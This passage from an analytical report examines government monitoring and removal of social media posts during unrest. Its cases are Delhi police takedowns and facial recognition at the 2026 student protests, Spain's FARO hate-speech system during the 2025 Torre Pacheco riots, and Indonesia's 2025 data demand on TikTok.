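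The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives users little protection against any of this. The central government can exempt whole agencies from the Act, and most of its duties do not apply to the investigation of offences. It also does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, which includes most of what monitoring tools collect. The government's November 2025 rules require companies to keep personal data and logs for at least a year, starting in May 2027 on the original timetable. Under the 2021 platform rules, the usual retention period is 180 days after a post comes down or a user closes an account.

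Longer retention helps police, because IP logs are often the only way to identify an anonymous organiser and investigations can take months. But it also means a whistleblower who stopped writing to an account in spring could still be identified the following winter.

The February 2026 rules, which also introduced the three-hour removal deadline, extend disclosure of users' identities beyond the police. A platform that offers tools for making AI-generated content must warn users that, if they misuse the tools, it may identify them to a complainant who is a victim or represents one. A woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video has a strong claim to know who made it, but a politician could make the same claim about a satirical clip. The rules allow disclosure only "in accordance with applicable law", so it is unclear whether the complainant needs a court order.

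### Tracing organisers without exposing critics

Data-disclosure orders are easiest to justify when an anonymous account tells a crowd where to assemble and what to attack. Removing the post does not stop its author from opening another account, and police need to identify the author to question them. In Nagpur, account data would also help show whether a threat came from nearby or from another country. An order for that purpose could be narrow, specifying the post and the offence and covering only registration details and logs from a few days around the violence.

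The April notice covered everything an account had done. In the July complaint, the security officer said the wireless message had leaked either through unauthorised access or through somebody on its official distribution network, and asked police to identify those responsible. If an official passed it on, logs from X might help police find that person. This leak may have put the chief minister at risk, but such logs could also expose an official who had leaked evidence of corruption.

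People who document attacks on minorities run a similar risk. In May, Telangana police cited Section 94 in their notice to X about 16 accounts that had published images of the Gudimalkapur clash. Someone who films a mob from a window may want the public to see the video without the mob learning their address. Police files can leak, and some witnesses fear the police too.

A wrongful disclosure is also harder to undo than a wrongful takedown, because X can restore a post but can't take back a name it has given the police. The impostor who posed as Delhi Police in autumn 2026 asked X to act against two groups' accounts. If a platform complied with a forged request for data, it would give a stranger a critic's phone number. The Sahyog forms that The Wire described are for removals, and Bhaaskaran wrote to X directly. Sending data demands through a similar portal would guard against impostors,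 but it wouldn't fix vague demands like his.

A magistrate could approve these demands within hours if police supplied the FIR and the post. When lives were in danger, officers could still act first and seek approval afterwards, as they can with interception. The platform could tell the user about the demand once the investigation no longer required secrecy.

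## Monitoring of the 2026 student protests in Delhi

In the summer and autumn of 2026, police in Delhi monitored posts about two waves of mass protest, the first over a leaked medical entrance exam and the second over the conduct of elections. Neither set one religious community against another. The monitoring is therefore a test case for the common fear that governments will use communal violence to justify monitoring posts and then monitor their critics.

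### An exam leak and a party named after cockroaches

On 3 May 2026, about 2.2 million people took NEET, the national entrance exam for medical schools, competing for about 130,000 places. Days later, officials discovered that the exam paper had probably leaked on Telegram and other platforms, and they voided the results, according to *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026). Around the same time, the Chief Justice compared young people who can't find work to cockroaches and parasites. Satirists responded with the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a play on the name of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and the exam scandal turned their meme into a pressure group.

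In June, with police permission, the CJP and student groups began a sit-in and hunger strike at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest site, to demand that the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resign. On 20 July they marched towards Parliament. Police say demonstrators tried to breach barricades and threw stones, and officers used canes, tear gas and pellet guns. Police counted more than 200 officers and over 65 protesters injured in the clashes, according to The Pioneer's *Probe into CJP protest examines alleged AI-assisted tactics* (2026). Inzamam and Kar, who covered the march, described police brutality. Police told the Supreme Court that the march was illegal and that they had not used excessive force, according to LiveLaw's *No Excessive Force Used Against Student Protesters, Parliament March Was Illegal*.

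### Removing insults to the prime minister

A week after the clashes, Delhi Police said they had told several platforms to remove posts and videos that abused Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to *Delhi Police cracks down on anti-Modi posts after protests* (Waje, 2026). The force's social media monitoring team was scanning platforms continuously and sending notices when it found such posts. Platforms had already taken down some of the posts.

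Delhi's police answer to the central Home Ministry, so officers working for Modi's government were getting insults to Modi removed. They cited the abuse itself, not a false claim or a call to violence. India has no general offence of insulting a prime minister, though a foul enough video might qualify as obscenity or criminal defamation. SFLC.in (2026) called the removals arbitrary and unconstitutional. The police announcement did not specify whether "scanning" was done by software or by officers scrolling through X.

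Users, journalists and civil society groups had also complained that platforms were quietly showing protest posts to fewer people. The reasons were unclear, according to SFLC.in's *Statement on Reports of Shadow Banning of Content* (2026). Reduced reach is harder to investigate than a removal because the post stays up and nobody gets a notice. The platforms' own ranking software could have reduced the posts' reach without any request from the government.

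Restrictions also affected people who were not simply posting abuse. In August, Singh named the fact-checker Mohammad Zubair, The Hindu, the Congress party's youth wing and the opposition politician Arvind Kejriwal among those whose posts on Meta's platforms were affected. Not every case can be attributed to Delhi Police, because Meta's software was mistakenly removing posts in the same weeks, including one by Modi.

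### The case against Meta's India head

On 29 July two BJP leaders in Telangana complained to Hyderabad's cybercrime police about doctored and abusive videos of Modi on Facebook and Instagram. The next day police opened two cases, naming Meta India, its head Arun Srinivas and several accounts, according to The Week. Police were examining whether Meta had failed to act after being told about the videos. Meta said it was cooperating.

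Prosecuting a local manager over users' posts is very unusual because safe harbour normally protects the company. The outcome may depend on who notified Meta of the posts, since a politician's complaint alone does not oblige a platform to act.

On the evening of 31 July, the state's Congress government removed V. Aravind Babu, the deputy commissioner in charge of cybercrime, from his post and told him to report to police headquarters. It did not officially link the transfer to the Meta cases. Unnamed official sources told The Week that the cases had annoyed the chief minister and senior police officers because the government had broadly supported the protests.

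If the sources are right, a government stopped its police from pursuing political speech, or at least punished an officer for doing so, but the speech was against the government's opponents. In June, the state's Cyber Security Bureau had asked X to remove a post mocking the state's chief minister. The Week's account does not suggest that SOCEYE, the city's monitoring system, found the videos of Modi. Two politicians brought the police a complaint about them.

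### Hundreds of removals in October

The second wave of protest began on 10 October. The CJP and opposition parties demanded the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, over the alleged illegal removal of 130 million people from the electoral rolls. Police fortified central Delhi and detained thousands of people, according to SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026). The same day, the IT ministry sent Meta its advisory about recommendation algorithms that favour a narrow set of narratives. The timing suggests a link to the protest, but officials could have been drafting the advisory for weeks.

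On Monday 12 October, police sources said that platforms had taken down around 300 posts allegedly meant to spread rumours or create unrest (Waje, 2026, *Delhi Police gets 300 social media posts taken down*). On Tuesday, a police source put the number at around 500 (webindia123, 2026, *Delhi Police take down nearly 500 Social Media posts*). The second figure could cover Tuesday alone or be a running total, so the total for the two days is somewhere between 500 and 800.

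Officials across India sent platforms an average of about 1,950 URLs a day between March and July, so 500 in a day from one force on one subject would equal about a quarter of the usual national volume.

Police had good reasons for some of these removals. They said that on 10 October accounts in Pakistan had falsely reported deaths at the protests, and a rumour like that can turn an angry crowd violent. They had also arrested a man accused of using AI to fabricate a video of a police officer sexually harassing a woman journalist. But women journalists had made real allegations of harassment against officers at the protests, which police were investigating separately. A reviewer in a hurry, or software looking for copies of the fake, could easily also remove posts about the real complaints.

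Sanjay Bhatia, an additional commissioner, gave two versions of the test that officers apply. In the first, police act on posts that are wrong, fake or synthetic *and* may involve a criminal offence. In the second, they act on a post that is "incorrect, false, based on rumours, artificially created", *or* capable of disturbing public order, *or* possibly criminal. Under the second version, a protester's post could be removed for overestimating the size of a crowd. Police also opened more than four cases against accounts for spreading "false narratives", a term that could cover much ordinary political argument.

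### Notices that police did not send

The notices that an impostor sent to X in the name of Delhi Police covered 42 URLs, according to SFLC.in (2026). Besides the two digital rights groups, they targeted the account @geoblockedindia and posts documenting censorship, citing grounds that included hate speech and criminal defamation. On the day X told the court about the forgery, the US-based Electronic Frontier Foundation published *When the Watchdogs Are Silenced* (York, 2026), which treated the notices as part of a crackdown on people who document censorship.

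The most alarming example of police using takedown powers against their critics is therefore not evidence about the police. It was plausible partly because officers had been sending notices about political posts for three months.

### Cameras, drones and the Ikshana van

Protesters at Jantar Mantar were watched on site as well as online. AI-enabled cameras from Delhi's "Safe City" project lined the surrounding streets, a permanent tower recorded day and night, and drones circled overhead. Photographers hired by the police moved through the crowd. Two police vehicles stood near the entrance. In the larger one, officers watched live camera feeds, according to Outlook India's *CJP Protest Under AI Watch* (2026). The smaller one, a van called Ikshana, had eight cameras and compared faces with police databases in real time.

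Police had also placed four facial-recognition units at the entrances and exits. A police source said the units scanned for wanted criminals, people evading arrest and *history-sheeters* (people on whom police keep a history sheet). The source also said police had used similar units at earlier gatherings (Mehrotra, 2026, *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site*).

A. A. Rahim, a Communist member of parliament, challenged the surveillance in the Supreme Court. In *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, Rahim (2026) names the camera company CP Plus as the maker of Ikshana. He alleges that officers wore smart glasses with facial recognition, that they checked some protesters' fingerprints with a phone app without arresting them, and that there were no signs about the face-scanning cameras. These are one side's claims, though police have acknowledged using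 facial recognition.

Kava and Karunakaran note in *Explained* that India has no dedicated law on facial recognition. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022 lets police take measurements from people they have arrested and some other groups, but Rahim argues that it doesn't cover a crowd at a lawful protest. The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reports that police had also said, in reply to a right-to-information request, that they had never assessed the system's effect on privacy. In August the Supreme Court asked the central government and Delhi Police to respond, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026).

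### The 2,873 matches

Police told the court that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between 20 and 26 July, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. They said it did not build or keep profiles of everyone present and contained only people accused of serious offences, according to Roy, in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. That would be a much narrower use than its critics describe, but the system has to measure a face before checking it against a list, so it must have scanned everyone within range, even if it discarded most of the results.

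The software turns a face into numbers, using measurements such as the distance between the eyes, and compares them with stored faces. Delhi Police said in 2022 that they treat a similarity score of 80% as a match. The score measures how alike two faces are, not the chance that the match is right. Suppose, for illustration, that the database holds 100,000 faces and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Each passer-by would have nearly a one in ten chance of matching a stranger, and about 950 people in a crowd of 10,000 would be wrongly matched.

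Some of the matches appear to have been wrong. A check of police, jail and court records for 205 of the people flagged found that at least 25 were in Delhi prisons on the dates the system placed them at the protest, according to Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary written for exam candidates. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI failures, recorded the same finding in *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026).

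That is an error rate of at least 12% among those checked. If the 205 were typical, which isn't certain, about 350 of the 2,873 matches would be wrong for this reason alone. The true number would be higher, because few people have evidence as strong as a prison register to prove where they were on 21 July, especially if they were at home.

Police figures conflict too. Brut's *Nearly 1,000 People Identified After 20 July Parliament March Had Criminal Records* cites a Times of India report that 989 of the 2,873 people had criminal records. That would mean about two-thirds had none, contradicting what police told the court. But the lower figure may count only people with certain kinds of record.

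These errors matter because the list had legal consequences. Civilsdaily reports that the Supreme Court quashed every case arising from the exam protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873 people. A software match may have determined whether they were investigated.

### Did the cameras connect to the monitoring of posts?

In court on 3 August, a lawyer opposing the government complained that the government had identified protesters only by facial recognition. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta replied that it was "not just facial recognition but social media and other things too", according to LiveLaw (2026). This is the best evidence linking social media to the identification of protesters. Police sources had already said that teams were studying video footage and social media content together. Open's *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest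 sites* reported that investigators were also looking more closely at related social media activity.

So officers combined social media posts with camera footage, probably using each to follow up leads from the other. A video posted by a protester could show them a face, and a name obtained from the cameras could lead them to an account. This is common in riot investigations, and police in Ujjain also reviewed viral videos alongside CCTV footage.

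This link is much looser than the one in Nagpur, where a single tool can search for a face across public posts. There is no evidence that Ikshana searches social media, or that the team sending notices about Modi used the cameras to choose its targets. Neither police nor their critics have shown that the two systems exchange data automatically. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar that he saw officers at a metro station pick out students from footage by their bags or the style of their masks, so the officers seem to have been comparing images by eye.

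Police sources also told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that some protesters had probably asked AI tools how to blunt tear gas, for instance with wet jute bags. The sources did not name an AI platform or say whether police had examined any devices. To prove the claim, police would need a protester's phone or an order requiring a chatbot company to disclose data, and either would reveal far more than a public post does.

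### Deepfakes, fraud and the government's defence

Maharashtra Cyber, which had searched for posts after the Nagpur riot, identified more than 500 profiles that used deepfakes, cloned voices and edited videos to spread false claims about the protests. Many of them had links to Pakistan and other countries, and authorities blocked hundreds of accounts and posts, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Disinformation During CJP Protests in Maharashtra*. This is an AI-written summary of news reports and may contain errors. The foreign links are plausible because foreign accounts had spread AI fakes during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan, but the summary doesn't explain how the profiles were traced.

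Removing deepfakes is among the easier decisions to defend. Unlike a crude joke about Modi, a cloned voice telling students that police have killed someone can do harm within minutes, and removing it takes no opinion out of the debate.

The government's broader defence is that political posts make up a small part of what it removes. Its evidence is the fact-check unit's claim in August that most of the content flagged by the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre concerned fraud, child abuse and offences against women and children. But the centre sent only a small share of all the URLs, so even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence of what Delhi Police removed in October.

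The main competing account is from SFLC.in, which followed restrictions on posts about the October protests as they happened and reproduced examples, noting that it did not endorse them. The people it described as speaking out online included journalists, opposition politicians, content creators and activists. The examples are good evidence that removals reached political speech, because readers can judge the posts for themselves.

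It can't establish what share of all removals was political. A group that follows protest posts will find mostly political removals, just as a centre that handles fraud complaints will find mostly fraud. Someone whose fake investment advert is removed is also unlikely to report it to a digital rights group. To settle the question, an independent researcher would need a random sample of the notices, sorted by subject and sending agency.

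### A plan to watch for radicalisation

In November, security agencies were working on a five-year national programme against radicalisation. Singh (2026), in *Govt to use AI to monitor radicalisation*, reported that an internal note proposes an AI-enabled National Radicalisation Monitoring and Analysis Centre, a cell in every state, and district committees led by the chief administrator and the police superintendent. Intelligence agencies and state police would work with educational institutions and civil society groups.

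The plan is still a proposal, and nothing in the note as reported connects it to the student protests. India has a serious terrorism problem, and the Pahalgam killings had happened only 18 months earlier. A national centre could also be easier to audit than dozens of city tools.

Radicalisation is a change in someone's beliefs that may never lead to violence, so software that looks for it has to judge opinions. That is harder than detecting a call to attack a mosque, which is already difficult but has recognisable content. Future attackers are also far rarer than inflammatory posts, so an even larger share of the flags would be wrong than on a quiet day in Hyderabad. Involving universities makes such mistakes more likely to affect students, who often try out extreme opinions and drop them.

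McConvey (2026) reported in October that Delhi Police intend to acquire AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial-recognition cameras (*Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*).

### What moved from one purpose to another

The clearest evidence of widening use is the police's own account of how they built their face databases. During the protests against a new citizenship law that began in December 2019, a Delhi Police spokesperson said the force had started with terror suspects, to protect national parades, then added people with criminal records, and then "law and order suspects" whom officers had picked out from old footage of "sensitive public protest venues", according to The Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify ‘habitual protesters’*. If those faces are still in the database that the cameras used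 in July 2026, some people could have matched because they had attended an earlier protest.

Police extended the technology from terrorism to protests, starting with those against the citizenship law, before they used it for communal violence. They later used it on people suspected of taking part in Delhi's 2020 riots, in clashes during the 2021 farmers' protest and in the 2022 Jahangirpuri riots, according to mahitiadhikar (2022), a blog that reposts news about right-to-information requests.

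In 16 months, Maharashtra Cyber went from monitoring posts about a communal riot to monitoring posts about a war and then student protests. Handling different kinds of false content is part of its job as the state's cybercrime agency, but staff who have spent a year treating angry posts as threats to public order may treat a protest about an exam the same way.

The legal powers used after communal violence needed little change to apply to the protests. Section 79(3)(b) lets officers send notices about anything they consider unlawful. Authorities used Section 163 of the criminal procedure code against inflammatory posts in Bhopal and in Delhi's cases against marchers in October. Both provisions are written broadly and cover more than riots.

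There is no comparable evidence for the software that monitors posts. Nagpur's tool gained new uses, but the known ones are fraud and trafficking. Delhi police have not named any software used in the July and October removals, and the Meta case in Hyderabad began with a complaint. A ban on using riot-monitoring software for political speech might therefore have changed nothing in July, since officers could have found the insults to Modi by searching for his name. A rule that police may not seek the removal of a post merely because it insults a politician would have barred those notices, however police found the posts.

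## Spain's hate-speech monitor and the Torre Pacheco riots of 2025

Spain's migration ministry tells the public far more about its monitoring software than the Indian police forces do about theirs. The ministry's Observatory on Racism and Xenophobia (OBERAXE) has published the method for its system, called FARO, and releases monthly figures. OBERAXE counts hateful posts, asks platforms to remove a small sample of them and sends possible crimes to prosecutors, but it is not a police body. FARO was four months old when riots broke out in Torre Pacheco, a town of about 40,000 people in the south-eastern region of Murcia.

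### The assault and the call for a "hunt"

On 9 July 2025 a 68-year-old man was beaten in Torre Pacheco, and he said three men of North African origin had attacked him without provocation. Two days later the conservative-led council held a protest against insecurity. Far-right groups joined it, and riots followed for several nights, according to The Local's *Disinformation catalyses anti-migrant unrest in Spain* (2025). Chronicle.lu's *Spain arrests 10 after far-right groups, migrants clash* (2025) reported that police fired rubber bullets at youths throwing bottles. After the second night, Martin's *Spain* (2025) reported five people hurt. Police eventually arrested 14 people, three of them over the original assault.

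As in Ujjain and Puranapul, the false claims grew out of a real event. People shared a 25-second video as footage of the assault, but it showed an attack on another man in Almería that May. Others posted the names and photographs of five supposed attackers, none of whom the victim recognised. OBERAXE covers both hoaxes in its special report on the riots, *Boletín extraordinario de monitorización del discurso de odio en redes sociales* (2025). Ashraf and Kietzmann (2025), in *Fact check*, also concluded that false claims and misleading videos had worsened tensions.

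Reuters journalists read dozens of posts in a Telegram channel called DeportThemNowSpain that urged people to attack Moroccans in Torre Pacheco or burn their homes, according to Chronicle.lu's *Moroccan community calls for calm after anti-migrant clashes in Spanish town*. Telegram closed the channel late on 14 July, after three nights of clashes. The Civil Guard, a national police force, arrested a man in Mataró, near Barcelona, and seized two computers. According to *Deport Them Now* (Maideu, Garrido Granger and Rivilla, 2025), the force said he held a leading position in the group behind the messages. He had allegedly called for a "hunt" of migrants.

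These posts were incitement in the narrow sense, and FARO could not have found them because it does not cover Telegram.

### How FARO works

OBERAXE began monitoring social media in 2020, when hostility towards Asian people rose during the pandemic. In 2022 it started logging posts in ALERTODIO, an application designed by the Polytechnic University of Valencia, according to Ministerio de Inclusión's *España acogerá la primera cumbre internacional sobre discurso de odio*. The AI came from a tool that LaLiga, Spain's professional football league, used to measure hate in posts about its matches. In October 2024 LaLiga agreed to hand the tool to the ministry, and the company Séntisis Intelligence adapted it.

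FARO collects public posts from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X through the platforms' official data connections, according to OBERAXE's *Nota metodológica Sistema FARO* (2025). It should therefore not be blocked the way Nagpur's bots might be. It searches by keyword, combinations of terms, and particular channels and profiles. AI models and more than 100,000 language rules then sort the posts into over 100 categories, covering the group attacked, the event that prompted the post, the kind of message and its tone. FARO mainly analyses text, and OBERAXE says it is working on analysing images, video and audio.

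OBERAXE divides the results into two layers. The strict layer contains posts that may be illegal or may break a platform's rules. They must refer directly to people in a target group, such as Muslims or migrants, and attack them for belonging to it. The broader layer contains intolerant speech that freedom of expression may protect, such as ambiguous insults, misinformation that stigmatises migrants, and support for anti-immigration measures that OBERAXE considers contrary to human rights. The published total of "detected messages" includes both layers.

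Explicit incitement against places of worship also belongs in the broader layer if the post does not attack people directly. Read literally, this rule means FARO could group a call to burn down an empty mosque with speech that OBERAXE never reports, which would be a serious gap in a tool for preventing riots.

OBERAXE staff review only a small part of what the software finds. For 2025 they planned to review 3,500 posts, or about 290 a month, all from the strict layer. One staff member analyses each post, a supervisor checks the result, and the team uses these judgements to train the software. Staff also read social media every day to find new code words and add them to the searches.

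### What the July 2025 figures measure

FARO detected 138,204 posts between 6 and 22 July 2025.

| Date (July 2025) | Posts detected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | 2,285 to 5,048 a day | The assault, on 9 July |
| 11 | 6,824 | Council protest; calls to attack foreigners |
| 12 | 33,046 | Clashes |
| 13 | 26,722 | Clashes |
| 14 | 12,128 | Telegram closes the channel |
| 17 | 8,247 | |
| 22 | 1,318 | |

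About 91% of the posts targeted North Africans, and 13% incited violence. The daily figures do not quite match the total. They add up to more than 140,000 even using the low end for each day that OBERAXE reported only as a range. OBERAXE does not explain the difference.

The surge probably came too late to serve as a warning. Reuters reported three nights of clashes by Monday 14 July, so the first was on Friday 11 July, although OBERAXE dates the first violence to the weekend. Friday's count of posts was only about a third higher than the busiest of the previous five days. The count jumped on Saturday, when police were already dealing with a riot. OBERAXE claims only that the posts may have contributed to the escalation. It has since asked scientists for advice on how hate speech spreads, in its *Análisis social de la propagación el discurso de odio en redes sociales*.

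OBERAXE also wrote that platforms had removed 22% of the 138,204 posts, and Orain's *Social media was filled with hate messages and calls for violence* (2025) repeated this. The claim can't be right if OBERAXE followed its own method, which was to report only a sample of posts to the platforms. Removing 22% of the total would have meant about 30,000 posts, nearly nine times as many as OBERAXE planned to report all year. Platforms probably removed 22% of the few hundred posts reported to them, perhaps 60 or 70 posts. Nobody knows how many of the other 138,000 came down. Ara's *Hate messages against North Africans skyrocket* (2025) similarly applied a 34% removal rate to all 184,000 posts that FARO had found between April and June.

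### Languages and errors

The company's technology specialises in Spanish, and OBERAXE does not mention any other language in its method. There is no evidence that FARO handles Catalan, Basque, Galician or Arabic. It may catch some Catalan posts because Catalan shares words with Spanish, including *moro*, a derogatory term for North Africans. Basque is unrelated to Spanish, so FARO would probably miss most Basque posts. Without Arabic, it would also miss Arabic-language threats against Jews, though it is meant to detect antisemitism.

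OBERAXE has not published an error rate. In July 2026, 16 months after the launch, its *Boletín mensual de monitorización del discurso de odio en redes sociales* (2026) still advised readers to treat the figures with caution because OBERAXE was optimising the AI. That month, 34% of the posts it analysed used irony or sarcasm, and 33% relied on images, video, memes or coded language. OBERAXE noted that the platforms' software has difficulty detecting such posts. Its own software must have the same difficulty, so the real share of these posts is probably higher.

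OBERAXE could easily publish an estimate of precision, since its staff already check whether each sampled post is reportable hate speech. With about 290 posts a month, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points.

The totals are also a poor guide to trends because they depend on search terms that staff keep changing and on how much data each platform provides. FARO detected 190,000 posts in July 2025 and 57,406 in July 2026. Most of that fall is probably real, since the riots happened in July 2025, but changes to the software could explain some of it.

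### What happens after a flag

If reviewers confirm that a post is reportable, OBERAXE first reports it as an ordinary user would. If the post is still up a week later, OBERAXE reports it again through a priority channel that platforms reserve for expert organisations. This is a sensible way to test how platforms treat ordinary complaints, but a bad way to stop a riot, because OBERAXE waits a week to use the more effective channel, and the worst of the violence in Torre Pacheco was over by then.

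In July 2026, platforms removed 12% of the reported posts after an ordinary report and another 58% after a priority report, so the reporting channel mattered a lot. X removed 93% in total, TikTok 88%, Facebook 74%, Instagram 71% and YouTube 14%. If the sample was still about 290 posts, each platform had perhaps 60. That is too few for the gap between X and TikTok to mean much, but YouTube's rate is clearly lower.

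The overall removal rate of 70% was more than three times the rate during the riots. It had been 62% in December 2025, according to the Ministerio de Inclusión's *La monitorización del OBERAXE logra con las plataformas un nuevo hito*. Regular contact with the companies may have helped. The ministry's *Las plataformas ya retiran de las redes sociales el 62%* (2026) reported that by May 2026 OBERAXE had met TikTok, Google, Meta and LaLiga three times in a working group. That list does not include X, which had the highest removal rate in July.

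Since 2023 OBERAXE has also sent possible hate crimes to the specialist prosecutors at the State Prosecutor's Office. The method has no step for identifying who wrote a post, so investigators would have to do that. Prosecutors opened 171 proceedings for racist discrimination in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to *El racismo lidera los delitos de odio investigados en España* (Anido, 2026). It isn't known how many began with FARO. The Civil Guard made the arrest in Mataró, and there is no evidence that FARO helped.

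### EU rules on notices, reasons and appeals

The European Union's Digital Services Act governs what platforms do with these reports. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content by giving its exact location and explaining why it is illegal. The platform must assess the notice carefully and tell the sender what it decided. A notice is not an order, but a platform that ignores one can lose its safe harbour if the notice makes the illegality obvious, much as under India's Section 79(3)(b).

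The author has much stronger rights than under India's Sahyog portal. The platform must give the author specific reasons for removing a post or reducing its reach, including which law or rule it applied and whether software was involved. The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and a person must supervise the decision on the complaint. An author who still disagrees can go to a certified dispute body or to court.

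These rights require the platform to tell the user, where relevant, that a notice prompted its decision, but to name the sender only if strictly necessary. A platform could therefore remove a post about Torre Pacheco without telling its author that a ministry had reported it.

Private groups also send such notices. The Spanish Roma organisation FSG took part in an EU-wide test of how platforms handle them, which it describes in *The European Commission publishes the results of the new monitoring cycle* (2026).

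### Is the state policing opinion?

The harshest criticism came after Spain launched a second tool, HODIO, in March 2026. The European Conservative's *Spain Introduces HODIO To Monitor Social Media Content* warned of political control over public debate. Volontè (2026), in *Deriva liberticida in Spagna con la piattaforma HODIO*, called HODIO a socialist "big brother" meant to intimidate the government's opponents.

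Some objections from the left predate FARO. La Marea (2021), a left-wing magazine, argued that society should debate automated detection before anyone adopts it, and should not base the choice on technical efficiency alone. In the same magazine, de Frutos (2021) asked how the AI in an earlier government protocol worked and what happened to users' data (*Cajas negras, redes sociales y transparencia*). OBERAXE has since answered much of the first question. On the second, it says that FARO uses public data, but it does not say how long it keeps posts or whether it stores their authors' names.

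The ministry's method also provides its best answer to the charge of policing opinion. OBERAXE accepts that free expression may protect hateful speech, and it asks platforms to remove only posts from the strict layer. Platforms can refuse, and often did in 2025. These limits are a good defence of the removals. There is no sign that FARO has led to anything like the Delhi police notices over insults to Modi.

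The defence is weaker for OBERAXE's statistics. Its special report described all 138,204 posts as reportable hate speech, although by its own definitions the total includes lawful opinions. A reader would conclude that the riots had produced 138,000 potentially illegal posts. Publishing separate counts for lawful and potentially illegal posts would fix this.

### HODIO and the 2026 election

HODIO (*Huella del Odio y la Polarización*, or "footprint of hate and polarisation") will combine data analysis with expert review and publish the level of hate on each social network every six months, according to the prime minister's office (La Moncloa, 2026). The government hopes this will push platforms to become safer. The first results were due around September 2026, but none seem to have appeared.

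Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez argued at the launch that hate had become a product because algorithms promote it to keep people hooked, according to a La Moncloa transcript (2026). He also said the accounts spreading it are generally bots. If so, counts like FARO's overstate how many people hold these views, and measuring how many users see hateful posts would be more useful than counting the posts.

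FARO kept operating through the general election campaign. On 17 November, 12 days before the vote, *La acampada por la vivienda y el anuncio electoral impulsan nuevos mensajes* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that OBERAXE had linked new hate messages in October to a housing protest camp and the election announcement. *Los mensajes de odio en redes bajan un 33 % en octubre* (Zahinos González, 2026) reported that the month's total fell by 33% to 64,625 messages. Such reports, even when accurate, are awkward coming from a ministry whose government is seeking re-election.

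*Claves del 29N* (Flores, Gutiérrez and Galán, 2026) reported that the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox won a broad majority on 29 November. Vox's leader in Murcia, José Ángel Antelo, had joined a protest during the riots and said of migrants that "not one will remain", and regional prosecutors looked at his statements. A new government could close FARO, or keep the software and change what it looks for, since OBERAXE itself sets the target groups, search terms and definitions.

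## Indonesia's content controls and the data demanded from TikTok after the 2025 unrest

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, known as Komdigi, can order a platform to remove a post, fine the platform and suspend its registration to operate in the country, whereas Spain's migration ministry can only ask for a post to be removed. In October 2025 Komdigi suspended TikTok's registration because the company would not hand over all the data the ministry wanted about live video during six days of unrest.

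### The protests and the end of live video

The protests began in late August 2025 over extra allowances for lawmakers and continued into September. Protesters also objected to police brutality. The August unrest killed at least ten people and injured dozens, according to MINA's *Indonesia suspends TikTok's operating license over incomplete data*. The unrest included rioting and looting, but the conflict was between citizens and the state, not between religious or ethnic communities.

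On 30 August, TikTok said it had "voluntarily" added safety measures because of the violence, and it switched off live streaming in Indonesia for several days. Alexander Sabar, the Komdigi director general who supervises digital platforms, said the next day that the ministry had not ordered the shutdown, according to Tempo's *Indonesian Minister Claims TikTok Voluntarily Shuts Down Live Feature During Mass Protest*. But in Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026), an advocate named Alia said that Komdigi had held private meetings with the platforms after the large demonstrations, and that TikTok and Instagram then disabled live video. Instagram did so only for users with fewer followers.

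Both accounts could be true, since a ministry that can suspend a platform's registration may not need to give an order. But a voluntary measure leaves no formal order whose legal basis users or others could dispute.

Live video can show a crowd where to gather, so there was reason to worry about it. Alia said protesters also used it to document police brutality and share information about routes. Instagram's rule was an odd compromise because it spared the accounts with the largest audiences but cut off a bystander next to a police line who had 200 followers.

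### What the ministry asked for and what it got

Komdigi asked for TikTok Live data from 25 to 30 August, covering traffic, streaming activity and monetisation, including the number and value of gifts, according to Tempo's *Indonesia Ensures No TikTok Access Restriction for Citizens Despite Suspension*. Gifts are virtual items that viewers buy for a streamer, who can turn them into money. Sabar said that accounts tied to online gambling had used live streams during the protests, The Jakarta Post's *Govt suspends TikTok registration over data sharing failures, ministry says* (2025) reported.

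The ministry summoned TikTok on 16 September and gave it a week to supply everything. In a letter dated 23 September, TikTok replied that it had internal policies for handling data requests and could not provide the data, according to VOI, an Indonesian news site. Komdigi suspended TikTok's registration on 3 October. The app and its live streaming kept working.

TikTok sent a second letter dated the same day as the suspension. It contained daily summaries of the increase in traffic, the amount of monetisation, and aggregate figures on monetisation that appeared to break the rules, according to VOI's *TikTok Sends Traffic And Monetization Data, Komdigi Revokes TDPSE Freeze*. The ministry accepted this and had lifted the suspension by 5 October.

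The Human Rights Foundation, a US campaign group, said in *APAC (Indonesia)* that TikTok's willingness to give the government live-stream data on protests was deeply concerning. But if the ministry's description is complete, TikTok handed over only totals, which do not reveal who was streaming or who sent a gift. The original request is more worrying because it is unclear from public reports whether it covered individual accounts, and data on gifts to individual streamers could show who had paid the people filming the protests.

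The totals also fit poorly with the ministry's stated reason for demanding the data, because six daily sums cannot show which accounts were advertising gambling. An investigator would need the names of suspect accounts and their payment records. The ministry either settled for less than it needed or cared more about establishing that TikTok must answer its demands.

### The legal basis for the demand

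Komdigi relied on Article 21(1) of Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which requires private platforms to give ministries access to their systems or data for supervision, in accordance with the law. No judge approved the request, which is also true of most Indian data-disclosure demands. But Indian police notices are normally part of the investigation of an offence, while "supervision" can cover almost anything a platform does.

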